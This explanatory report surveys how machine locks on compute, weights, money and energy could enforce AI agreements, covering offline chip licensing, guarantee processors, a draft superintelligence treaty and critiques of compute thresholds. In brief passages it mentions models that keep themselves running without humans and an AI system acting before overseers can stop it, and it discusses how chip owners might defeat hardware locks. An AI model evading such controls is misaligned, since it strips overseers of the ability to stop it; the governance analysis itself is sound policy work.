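# Which Resources Machines Can Lock: Compute, Money and Energy versus Knowledge and Force

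## What it means for a machine to lock a resource

Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), whether between companies or between states, need some means of enforcement, and some proposals give part of that job to machines. For example, a chip might slow down when its owner breaks an agreed limit, or a sum of money might pass automatically to the other side. Such schemes work only on things that somebody can switch off or withhold without the user's cooperation. Power lines and rented computers meet this condition, but published methods, files on someone else's disk and armies mostly do not. Whether a thing can be locked depends on where it is and what it needs to keep working, and only partly on what kind of thing it is.

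Here, a *lock* is a mechanism that stops anyone from using a resource unless a set condition holds, whatever the user wants. A familiar example is the prepaid electricity meter, which counts down the credit a customer has bought and cuts off the power at zero. According to *Unable to Top Up*, a help page from the British supplier ScottishPower, the meter first draws on built-in emergency credit (£10 in summer, £30 in winter) and then changes to a "Disabled Mode" until a new payment lets the customer reconnect. *Self-disconnection and self-rationing final proposals* (2020), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, calls this "self-disconnection", although the household decides nothing at the moment the power goes off.

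An *escrow* is an asset that someone places with a third party or a program, which returns it or forfeits it under agreed conditions. One example is a tenant's deposit in an English custodial scheme. Shelter's *Tenancy deposit protection schemes* describes how the landlord pays the deposit into an account that the scheme's administrator holds until the tenancy ends. If the landlord and tenant then disagree about damage or unpaid rent, the administrator keeps the money until they settle the dispute, as nidirect's *Custodial scheme* explains for Northern Ireland. England also allows insured schemes, in which the landlord keeps the deposit and pays a premium against the risk of failing to return it. This may protect the tenant just as well, but it is not an escrow, because one of the interested parties holds the money.

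A lock stops someone from using a resource, while an escrow takes away its value and can hand that value to somebody else. Lenders in poorer countries now sell solar kits and phones on credit with a remote switch that disables the device after a missed payment. Like ordinary collateral, the switch gives the borrower something to lose, but it gives the lender nothing to recover. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, studied this kind of lock in Uganda with Fenix International, a solar company that offered school-fee loans to existing customers. For some borrowers, the company would disable the solar kit if they fell behind, and for others the kit would keep working. The share of borrowers who repaid in full was 19 percentage points higher with the lock. About a third of the total improvement in repayment came from riskier borrowers declining the loan, and the rest from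 borrowers trying harder to pay.

However, the lock did not force people to pay, because a lock only withholds something, and people can always decide to go without it. Average repayment rose from 62% to 73%, which still left more than a quarter of the money outstanding, and the median household with a secured loan spent 50 of the first 200 days without light.

Laws and promises work through the user's choice instead. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) argues that a rule guides conduct only where breaking it is still a practical option. A driver can exceed the speed limit and take the fine, but the driver of a golf cart kept on its path by satellite positioning has nothing to obey or disobey (an example the paper takes from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword). *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) argues that law relies on sanctions after the fact, whereas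 software prevents the forbidden act. Grimmelmann also thought software more fragile than law, because hackers can turn it to other ends and no human reviews its unintended effects. A bare promise is weaker than either, since only the promisor's later choice and reputation back it.

In practice, locks and laws depend on each other. The machine does the locking, but legal rules decide who may install the lock and who may touch it. According to Ofgem's *Prepayment meters consumer guidance*, a supplier that wants to impose a prepaid meter for debt must first make a welfare visit and try at least ten times to contact the customer. It may not impose one at all on a household that depends on powered medical equipment. A supplier that has met these rules can get a warrant or switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely. The law also forbids customers to move the meter themselves.

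### What goes into an AI model

A current AI *model* is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In *training*, the developer runs large amounts of data through the network, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The finished weights are a file that a computer can copy like any other. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which is called *inference*. *Algorithms* are the methods written into the source code, including the network's design and the training procedure. A better algorithm achieves the same ability with less computing.

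*Compute* is processing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) reports that AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach that threshold. Twenty thousand such chips, working together at full rate, would need about 58 days.

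This is why training at the frontier happens in large data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By their estimate, running a single copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, although serving millions of customers takes many copies. It is therefore much easier to control the training of a large model through chips than to control the running of one copy.

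### Four tests

A resource is *rival* if one party's use leaves less for others. While one company's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, but any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists distinguish this from whether a resource is *excludable*, meaning that someone can keep a particular party from using it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) bases a theory of economic growth on the observation that technology is nonrival and only partially excludable. A second factory can use a new design without leaving less of it for the first, and the inventor can keep only some competitors from using it.

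Rivalry matters most for locks after a break-in. Sastry and colleagues point out that a hacker who gets into somebody's chips can use them only until the owner notices and removes the hacker. The owner then has all the capacity back. The theft of a file can't be reversed this way, because the thief's copy works as well as the original. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, to show how hard it is to govern an algorithm.

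The second test is whether using the resource requires continuing supply or permission from outside. Prepaid electricity meters, for example, need new valid codes to accept credit. A circular to municipalities from South Africa's national Department of Cooperative Governance (DCoG) and National Treasury (2024) warned that the numbers identifying each code would run out on 24 November 2024. Meters that nobody had reset by then would stop accepting credit, and their owners could not buy power. A person who has learned a recipe can keep using it without any such supply or permission. A chip needs a constant supply of electricity, but cutting the power stops permitted work along with forbidden work. A lock that blocks only the forbidden work has to rely on more specific permission, not on supply alone.

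A *control point* is a place where the resource must pass and where someone can stop it, such as a bank's ledger or the login system of a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet. Control points differ in how often they can be used and how easily people can get around them. A bank can refuse every payment, but a chip factory can refuse a buyer only once, before delivery. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on checking claims about AI, notes that a developer can escape controls that depend on the location or shipment of chips by renting capacity in another country.

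The last test is *custody*, which is physical or technical possession as distinct from legal ownership. A prepaid meter does well on the first three tests, but it hangs in the customer's home. Soodyal, in *Eskom urges ‘zero buyers’ to come forward*, reports that the South African power company Eskom counted 1.7 million prepaid customers who were not paying for their electricity. The company believes they tampered with their meters or bought codes from illegal sellers. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, put Eskom's losses from meter tampering and illegal connections at 30 billion rand in one financial year. A crude lock can fail on a very large scale when the person it restrains has possession of it. Such a failure can be partly reversed. When technicians moved meters to the new code system, about 400,000 of the non-payers became paying customers.

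The table applies the four tests to ten resources. The last column gives a first answer to whether anyone can lock each resource against the party using it.

| Resource | Rival? | Needs outside supply or permission? | Control point? | Who has custody? | Lockable against the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | Yes | Power always; permission only if the maker built that in | Factory and export, before delivery; the grid afterwards | The user | Weakly, unless the chip needs renewed permission |
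| Rented cloud compute | Yes | Yes, throughout | The provider's account system | The provider | Yes |
| Grid electricity | Yes | Yes, every second | Line, substation, meter | The supplier, up to the meter | Yes, with losses to tampering |
| Money in a bank | Yes | Yes, for each payment | The bank | The bank | Yes |
| Self-held cryptocurrency | Yes | The network must record a transfer; no single company need approve it | Exchanges, when the owner wants ordinary money | Whoever knows the secret key | Mostly no, unless the owner commits it first |
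| Algorithms | No | No | None after publication | Everyone who has learned them | No |
| Weights behind an interface | No | Yes, for each request | The interface | The developer | Yes |
| Copied weights | No | Hardware and power, but no permission | None for the file | Everyone with a copy | No |
| Expertise | The expert's hours are, the knowledge is not | No | Borders and payrolls | The expert | No |
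| Armed force | Yes | Fuel, ammunition, pay | Supply lines | The force itself | Mostly no |

Rivalry is a poor guide to the last column. Weights are nonrival in both of their rows, yet a developer who keeps the file on its own servers and answers customers' requests through an interface can cut off any customer instantly. Once a customer has downloaded the file, the developer can do nothing to that copy, even if it is identical to the developer's own. Similarly, a court can order a bank to freeze an account, and the bank's computers then refuse payments, but an owner can still spend gold from their own vault until someone takes it. The same distinction applies between chips a company rents and chips it keeps in its own building. Each pair involves the same kind of resource, but the two cases differ in who holds it and whether using it requires permission.

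Some resources that machines cannot lock depend on ones they can. A stolen model cannot run without chips and electricity, and an expert with a new training method needs a cluster to test whether it works at scale. A lock on compute can therefore indirectly limit the use of algorithms and weights. How much it limits them depends on how much compute they need, and one copy of a finished model may need little.

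### The claim about compute

Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that compute is the most feasible input to AI for governments to govern, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a very concentrated industry produces it. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, easy to share and hard to control. Most of the debate about locks on AI starts from this argument, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board repeats it almost point for point.

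Excludability makes a lock possible, and the other properties help in running it. A lock needs a measurable condition, and chips can be counted and have known speeds. Whoever runs the scheme also has to know that the chips exist, which is easier when they fill a building the size of several football fields. Chip production is concentrated in a few companies, which creates points of control. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces.

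Sastry and colleagues graded each input on excludability, and the grades are less stark than their summary. Compute scores high and algorithms score low, but data, human talent and trained models all score medium. The medium grade for trained models seems to average two quite different cases, models whose files are guarded and models whose files are published.

Sastry and colleagues also base their argument for excludability on possession. Anyone who wants to use the chips must either have them or rent them, and whoever has them can keep others out, if necessary by unplugging them. This explains convincingly how a cloud company can refuse a customer. It is much less helpful to two governments that each own their chips and want to limit one another, because the lock then has to restrain whoever possesses the chips. Sastry and colleagues do discuss remote enforcement built into hardware, but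 whether such a lock would hold against the chip's owner is a separate engineering question.

The claim may also weaken with time. Heim and colleagues, who wrote the plain-language summary of the work, accept that as algorithms and hardware improve, any given level of ability takes less compute and so becomes harder to detect and withhold. They reply that the most capable models should still come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. This supports policies aimed at the most capable models but does little for policies aimed at a fixed level of danger. Specialised models can also surpass human performance with far less compute than leading general models use, as AlphaFold 2 did.

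Experts disagree even more widely about whether rival states could build checks into the chips themselves. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

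## Four views of how far such locks reach

Even if governments could buy a chip that its owner could not free from an agreed limit, specialists would still disagree about how much it could do. Some think it would be enough to govern AI as a whole. Others think it would only gain time, that it would restrain the wrong thing, or that it would give someone a dangerous power.

### Compute is enough

On one view, whoever controls chips also controls what people can do with algorithms, weights and skill, because nobody can train or run a model without chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) used this idea as the basis for a plan for agreements between states in *Part III* of a series of reports for the British research funder ARIA.

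Their plan depends on a *guarantee processor*, a second processor that the maker seals in with an AI chip to check or limit what the chip does. In the mildest version, owners may run anything they like but can use the guarantee processor to prove a claim to outsiders, for instance that no training run exceeded an agreed size. In a stricter version, it enforces rules, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of compute unless the model passes safety tests. The chip might also need an operating licence that expires, so a government could shut down a particular owner's chips by declining to renew their licences.

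Such chips could restrict some things that nobody can lock directly, such as the weights of a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could refuse to send the weights to any machine without a guarantee processor. The weights would still be an ordinary file, but they would never reach a computer that doesn't enforce the rules.

Aarne and Petrie respond to the objection that better algorithms reduce the need for chips in the same way as Heim and colleagues. They argue that the best models should still come from whoever has the most chips, and add that these owners can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. An agreement therefore needs to govern only "the ever-moving frontier" and can probably leave out the gaming chips in people's homes. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre suggests instead that an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects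 nuclear facilities, could lower the limit on compute to make up for better algorithms.

The boldest part of Aarne and Petrie's plan is a mutual veto over compute, which would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute through the operating licences. A narrower version would let a bloc stop only new kinds of training runs or large new deployments, but it would be harder to build. The veto is meant to reassure the rivals of a state that leads in AI. Aarne and Petrie worry that such a state could use its AI to extend its lead until its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. They list other ways to reassure these rivals, including caps on training compute, a duty to share leading models and a joint international project.

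Aarne and Petrie intend the veto to give a lagging state something to bargain with, so that the leader has a reason to slow down or share its technology. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly. They compare it with a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance in AI. They write that their version would be less explosive, "both literally and figuratively".

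A state that accepted this arrangement would leave some of its most valuable machines at a rival's mercy. To show why it might agree, Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either keep an agreement, which preserves the present balance of power, or break it and race. They assume that winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and that whoever breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, even a 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could keep both sides in the agreement.

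In a rough calculation, if the present balance is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying in the agreement. If catastrophe counts as worse than defeat, staying is better. A leader who cares more about winning, or who thinks catastrophe unlikely, would still leave. The agreement's stability depends at least as much on what leaders believe about the danger as on the quality of the chips.

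The same reasoning makes Aarne and Petrie cautious about hard locks. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a flaw can remove the limits on its own chips while its rival's chips stay restricted. If chips only report what they do, the rival can stop complying as soon as it detects the breach. They conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided it deals with the risks.

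This view is weakest on the small amounts of compute that it leaves alone. Aarne and Petrie accept that a chip cannot detect malice, because a search for security holes in a program looks the same whether the searcher wants to repair them or exploit them. They also admit that small stocks of untracked chips may be dangerous, in which case the world would have to rely on the police and intelligence services. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon also remains dangerous when better models exist elsewhere, unless those models supply a defence in time.

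### Locks buy time

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) starts from a danger of this fixed kind. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers want to halt the development of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build another model that would, or be modified to do either.

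Once somebody had trained such a model, a cluster of a few chips could run it, so governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not be enough, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model.

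He lists fifteen developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches that need far less training compute, including gains from running models for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can keep themselves running without humans |
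| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes, such as a war or a larger number of AI powers |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

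These are one researcher's judgements, but they follow a pattern. Everything that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involves knowledge or weights, which people can copy. A government that loses track of a chip can in principle find it again, because the chip is only in one place at a time. Training over many small clusters fits the pattern less well, because anyone can learn the method, yet Barnett rates it as only difficult. This may be because governments could respond by restricting the memory or the size of unmonitored clusters. If the pattern is right, locks on chips protect the things governments have the best chance of recovering, and governments need other ways to protect the rest.

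Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that is meant to do both. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for uses that the technical body considers safe, such as self-driving cars. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to report its code and data in advance, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

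The ban would start below the level developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they wanted to leave room for better algorithms.

The treaty would also require each country, within 120 days, to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Each country would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

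The limit of 16 is based partly on how fast that many chips can compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running low-precision arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore evade monitoring quite easily, but would need two years to break the ban.

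Very little of this is a lock in the strict sense. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote control, so they rely on inspectors and on knowing where the chips are. Once the chips are in declared places, other countries can also disable them more easily if their owner breaks the treaty.

Better algorithms would shorten the two-year margin. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also fear sudden advances and entirely new approaches that need few chips from the start.

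The treaty would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would look for violations through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Controlling the chips would help, because monitored training runs could use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

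Even so, this is likely to be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Barnett notes that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes. Interviews with researchers are useful only while humans do the research, and AI companies are racing to automate it. The treaty would also subject scientists to a lot of surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but others will object to restricting a whole field of science to prevent something that may not happen.

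Aarne and Petrie's plan and the draft treaty share many measures, including registers of chips, inspections and limits on training. They differ on whether safety means keeping the most careful developers ahead or preventing anyone from reaching a certain level of ability. Better algorithms are tolerable if the goal is to keep careful developers ahead, but every published improvement weakens a lock meant to hold everyone below that level.

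### Compute is the wrong thing to lock

Most proposed locks use the amount of training compute as their condition. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that this amount is a poor guide to danger. She wrote mainly against American and European rules that singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations, respectively, for extra scrutiny, and she found no clear justification for either number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Some known harms of larger models, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, also appear far below both thresholds.

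Hooker also pointed out that good data and better training methods let small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed the older model BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in the network. This is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it seems, because a developer can use a great deal of compute on a small model by training it on more data.

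Hooker proposed replacing a fixed number with a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released that year, together with an index of several measures of risk. That might work well for a regulator deciding which companies to examine. It is harder to build into a chip, which can count operations much more easily than it can measure a model's abilities.

Another problem is that compute can be added after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match those above it if its user uses more compute to run it. Beyond a certain point, people need further research to make good use of the extra compute. However, a threshold that counted this compute would depend on how each person used the model, not just on the model itself.

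The problem is serious for rules about training, but less so for locks on chips in general, because running a model for longer also takes chips. Barnett suggests that running models at a dangerous scale may be possible only on large clusters, which governments would already monitor under his plan. The policy writer Dean Ball adds in his Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give companies another reason to look for methods that use less compute. If he is right, a lock on compute would speed up research that weakens the lock.

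Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports his argument that AI is "just distributed computing". To govern it as a general capability, governments would need total control of the world's distributed computers, which Mueller calls unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Ansari also warns that if developers keep getting better at training models across scattered machines, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Aarne and Petrie's plan is more modest than the one Mueller attacks, since it covers only specialised chips in data centres. His objection defeats their plan only if dangerous work can move to other computers.

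Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would put the locks somewhere else. Luuk's target is the idea of making AI safe by keeping it less intelligent, which is what limits on training try to do. He describes the impact of an AI system as a sum of three terms:

IKC + KC + C

*I* stands for intelligence, *K* for relevant knowledge, and *C* for control, meaning the actions the system has permission and the means to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the system achieves by discovering new things, the second what it achieves by following known recipes, and the third what it can do through access alone. Luuk illustrates the third with a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state.

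A system with great intelligence, moderate knowledge and little control might have *I* = 1, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1. Its impact would be 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.2. Halving its intelligence would lower this only to 0.175, but halving its control would lower it to 0.1. Luuk therefore wants the operators of critical infrastructure to give AI systems as few permissions as possible and to require independent approval for sensitive actions, if possible with a physical key. He also wants developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of training data, and operators to divide such knowledge so that no system can reach all of it.

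Luuk tested the idea in a simulation where artificial agents looked for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. With probability β, an agent chose the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it chose at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)*r*. As useful hypotheses become very rare, one agent's advantage over another approaches the ratio of their β values but never exceeds it. Luuk gave the superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and the ordinary agent 0.1, which capped the advantage at ninefold. In a digital setting with quick tests, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast. When ten of the steps required a slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times.

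This result is less informative than it looks. Every term of the formula contains *C*, so halving control always halves the impact, whatever the other values are. The ninefold ceiling follows from the numbers Luuk chose, and it rises to a thousandfold against an agent that searches almost at random. Unsurprisingly, a compulsory wait slows a fast worker proportionally more than a slow one. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. He accepts that his measures are weakest in purely digital settings, such as automated money transfers, where an AI system might act before anyone could stop it.

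The practical case for Luuk's locks is stronger than the mathematical one. The operator of a power station has custody of its controls and wants the lock to work, so nobody has to restrain an unwilling owner. Because the locks depend on a willing owner, they may stop an intruder or a misbehaving AI system, but they won't restrain a government that deliberately gives its AI systems control over its weapons.

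Supporters of compute thresholds accept many criticisms of them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe thresholds as "one tool among many" and expect capability tests to supplement them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that compute is a sensible way to decide which models to examine because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

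Scher and colleagues also doubt that protecting likely targets could replace limits on AI. They expect at least some attacks, possibly with biological weapons, to remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders can eventually win, as perhaps in computer security, AI may be able to attack before they have strengthened all the targets.

### A lock is itself a power

A lock on a country's chips gives somebody else power over its economy. Ansari notes that remote switches would concentrate this power in the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, and he expects chip-importing states to resist. Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, but that agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot remotely switch off their nuclear facilities.

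The companies and governments whose cooperation a lock would need have objected publicly. American politicians had called for tracking features in exported chips before China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that chips should never contain them, because a switch outside the owner's control is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit.

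Both parties had interests to protect, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips in China and the Chinese government was the most likely target of an American switch. Their objection still matters because a lock on exported chips needs a manufacturer willing to build it and a customer willing to buy the chips. The objection applies most clearly to a switch that one government controls alone. Aarne and Petrie want rival states to design or check the mechanism together, which would answer the charge of a secret backdoor but would not remove the risk that someone finds a flaw later.

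Powerful states can also refuse in practice. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without locks. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because they encourage the rival to develop its own industry. A country that imports all its chips would instead have to accept the lock or do without the chips, and it would probably have little say in the rules.

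Abuse within a country is another worry. Ansari fears that large AI companies could capture the regulator, and that authorities could suppress academic and open-source research. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but warn about centralising control over such an important technology. They recommend that governments limit these measures to the largest risks and to specialised AI chips, so that ordinary consumers notice little.

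Aarne and Petrie would build protections into the lock itself. Small clusters could remain free to run anything, and a model could stay approved forever once the authorities had approved it. They also note that chips that only report their activity give governments no new way to stop anyone. They suggest that an operating licence should need a signature from only one of several major states, so that disabling somebody's chips would require all of those states to refuse.

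This protection conflicts with the mutual veto. If any one signature keeps a chip running, no bloc can shut down another bloc's chips, and a lagging state has nothing to bargain with. If every bloc has to sign, each has a veto, but it can also use that veto in a trade dispute or a war unrelated to AI. Requiring only some of the signatures would weaken both the protection and the veto. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, because a bloc that can disable a rival's chips for a good reason can also disable them for a bad one.

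Aarne and Petrie answer more generally that governments will adopt such a scheme only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Governments that believed this would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and locks could make that oversight more private and more international. This is a fair point about governments that are already alarmed, but it gives a weaker state little reason to trust whoever controls the locks.

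### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom of research is worth giving up for safety. Much of the rest depends on six questions of fact:

1. **Can a chip be locked against the party that owns it?** The mutual veto requires it. If the answer is no, agreements between states have to rely on inspection, as the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues does.
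2. **How much can cloud companies and electricity suppliers cut off?** They already control access for their customers, so they may be able to enforce some limits without any new chips. They may be of little use against a state that owns its own data centres and power stations.
3. **What can a deposit or a frozen account secure?** States that refuse a switch in their chips might agree to put money at risk instead, if both sides can find someone they trust to hold it.
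4. **Can anyone withhold weights, algorithms and expertise?** Scher and colleagues need to restrain research, and Luuk needs to keep dangerous knowledge out of reach. Both plans suffer if such things spread whatever governments do.
5. **How quickly do better algorithms make up for withheld compute?** The answer determines how long a lock on chips stays useful, and how soon Barnett's fixed danger comes within reach of small clusters.
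6. **Can anyone lock weapons, and can force open the other locks?** A veto over compute restrains a powerful state only if that state cannot simply take control of the chips, or frighten the other side into renewing the licences.

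## Can a chip be locked against the party that owns it?

When two governments agree to limit each other's AI, each keeps its chips in its own data centres. The lock therefore has to be inside the chip and keep working while the owner's engineers try to remove it. This is much harder than locking a prepaid electricity meter against a household, and customers have bypassed many of Eskom's meters.

Engineers have published several designs for a lock that might hold against a chip's owner, but there is no public record of anyone building one and testing it against physical attack. Simpler measures, such as checking which country a chip is in, are much closer to use, and the US Congress may soon require some of them.

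### Licences, security blocks and guarantee processors

*Offline licensing* is the design closest to the prepaid meter. The chip counts its own work, in operations or hours, for instance. To keep it running at full speed, the owner needs a licence, a short file from some authority stating how much more work the chip may do. The authority adds a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip checks the signature, accepts the new allowance and counts it down. The method is called offline because the chip does all this without a connection to the authority.

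Ansari reports that in a version by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance, so a 58-day training run would take almost 16 years. The researchers compare their scheme to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. AI chips already have some of the necessary parts. Nvidia's H100 counts its operations, carries keys fused into it at the factory, and checks the signature on its *firmware*, the built-in software that controls a device, before running it. But the counters are meant for debugging, and owners can reach them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers a lock based on these counters the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

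A licence of this kind limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering companion to their plan for a mutual veto, suggests that the authority could renew a licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner kept to the rules. The licence could then help enforce any rule that auditors can check. The owner could still break the rules until the current licence ran out, so the authority would want short licences. But a fault at the authority's office would then soon stop permitted work as well.

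A chip with a single licence check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's own design for an off-switch, which Ansari describes, spreads the check over thousands of *security blocks*. Each block is a circuit of fewer than 40,000 transistors that controls a small part of the chip's essential logic. It works in this order:

1. The block generates a random number.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.
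3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the chip.
4. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance, which then falls with each authorised computation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the logic, and the resulting faults make the chip useless.

Ten thousand such blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An owner would have to defeat many of them, but they are spread across the whole chip with no common barrier to protect them. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors is too few. Experience with bank cards and payment terminals suggests that resisting physical attack takes extra circuitry, power and design effort, which Petrie's estimate leaves out. Even blocks four times as large would fill only 2% of the chip, so design work may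 be a bigger obstacle than space.

The guarantee processor puts all the checks in one well-protected place. Petrie and Aarne propose giving it direct access to the path an AI chip uses to exchange data with other chips, for example by modifying the network card. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a processor on this path could stop a forbidden run even if nobody trusted the AI chip itself. It could also check more complicated rules than a licence can, without showing a developer's secrets to an auditor. Its design would be public so each side could search it for backdoors, and any change to the rules would need approval from a set number of the parties.

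A *secure enclosure* would protect the device from tampering. How strong it has to be depends on whether the owner wants to cheat in secret. If so, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough, provided that inspectors look at it. An owner who has decided to leave the agreement openly doesn't care about being discovered, so Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before anyone can bypass the checks or extract the secret keys. It might do this by blowing microscopic fuses.

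A mechanism that destroys expensive chips must almost never go off by mistake, and technicians must still be able to cool and maintain the machines. Petrie and Aarne guess that the whole device could add 1–2% to costs before developers found it a significant burden, or 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much a cluster would slow down if all its traffic passed through guarantee processors. The enclosure is also a single point of failure, since an attacker who gets past it has defeated all the protections. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

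### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify an owner's claims and seven enforce rules. Ansari used published work to rate how ready each one was, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Several received two ratings because a simple version is further along than a robust one.

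| Ansari's rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working products or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records; rough power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls; closing cloud accounts |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; a chip registry; location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations; proof of how a developer trained a model; guarantee processors; off-switches |
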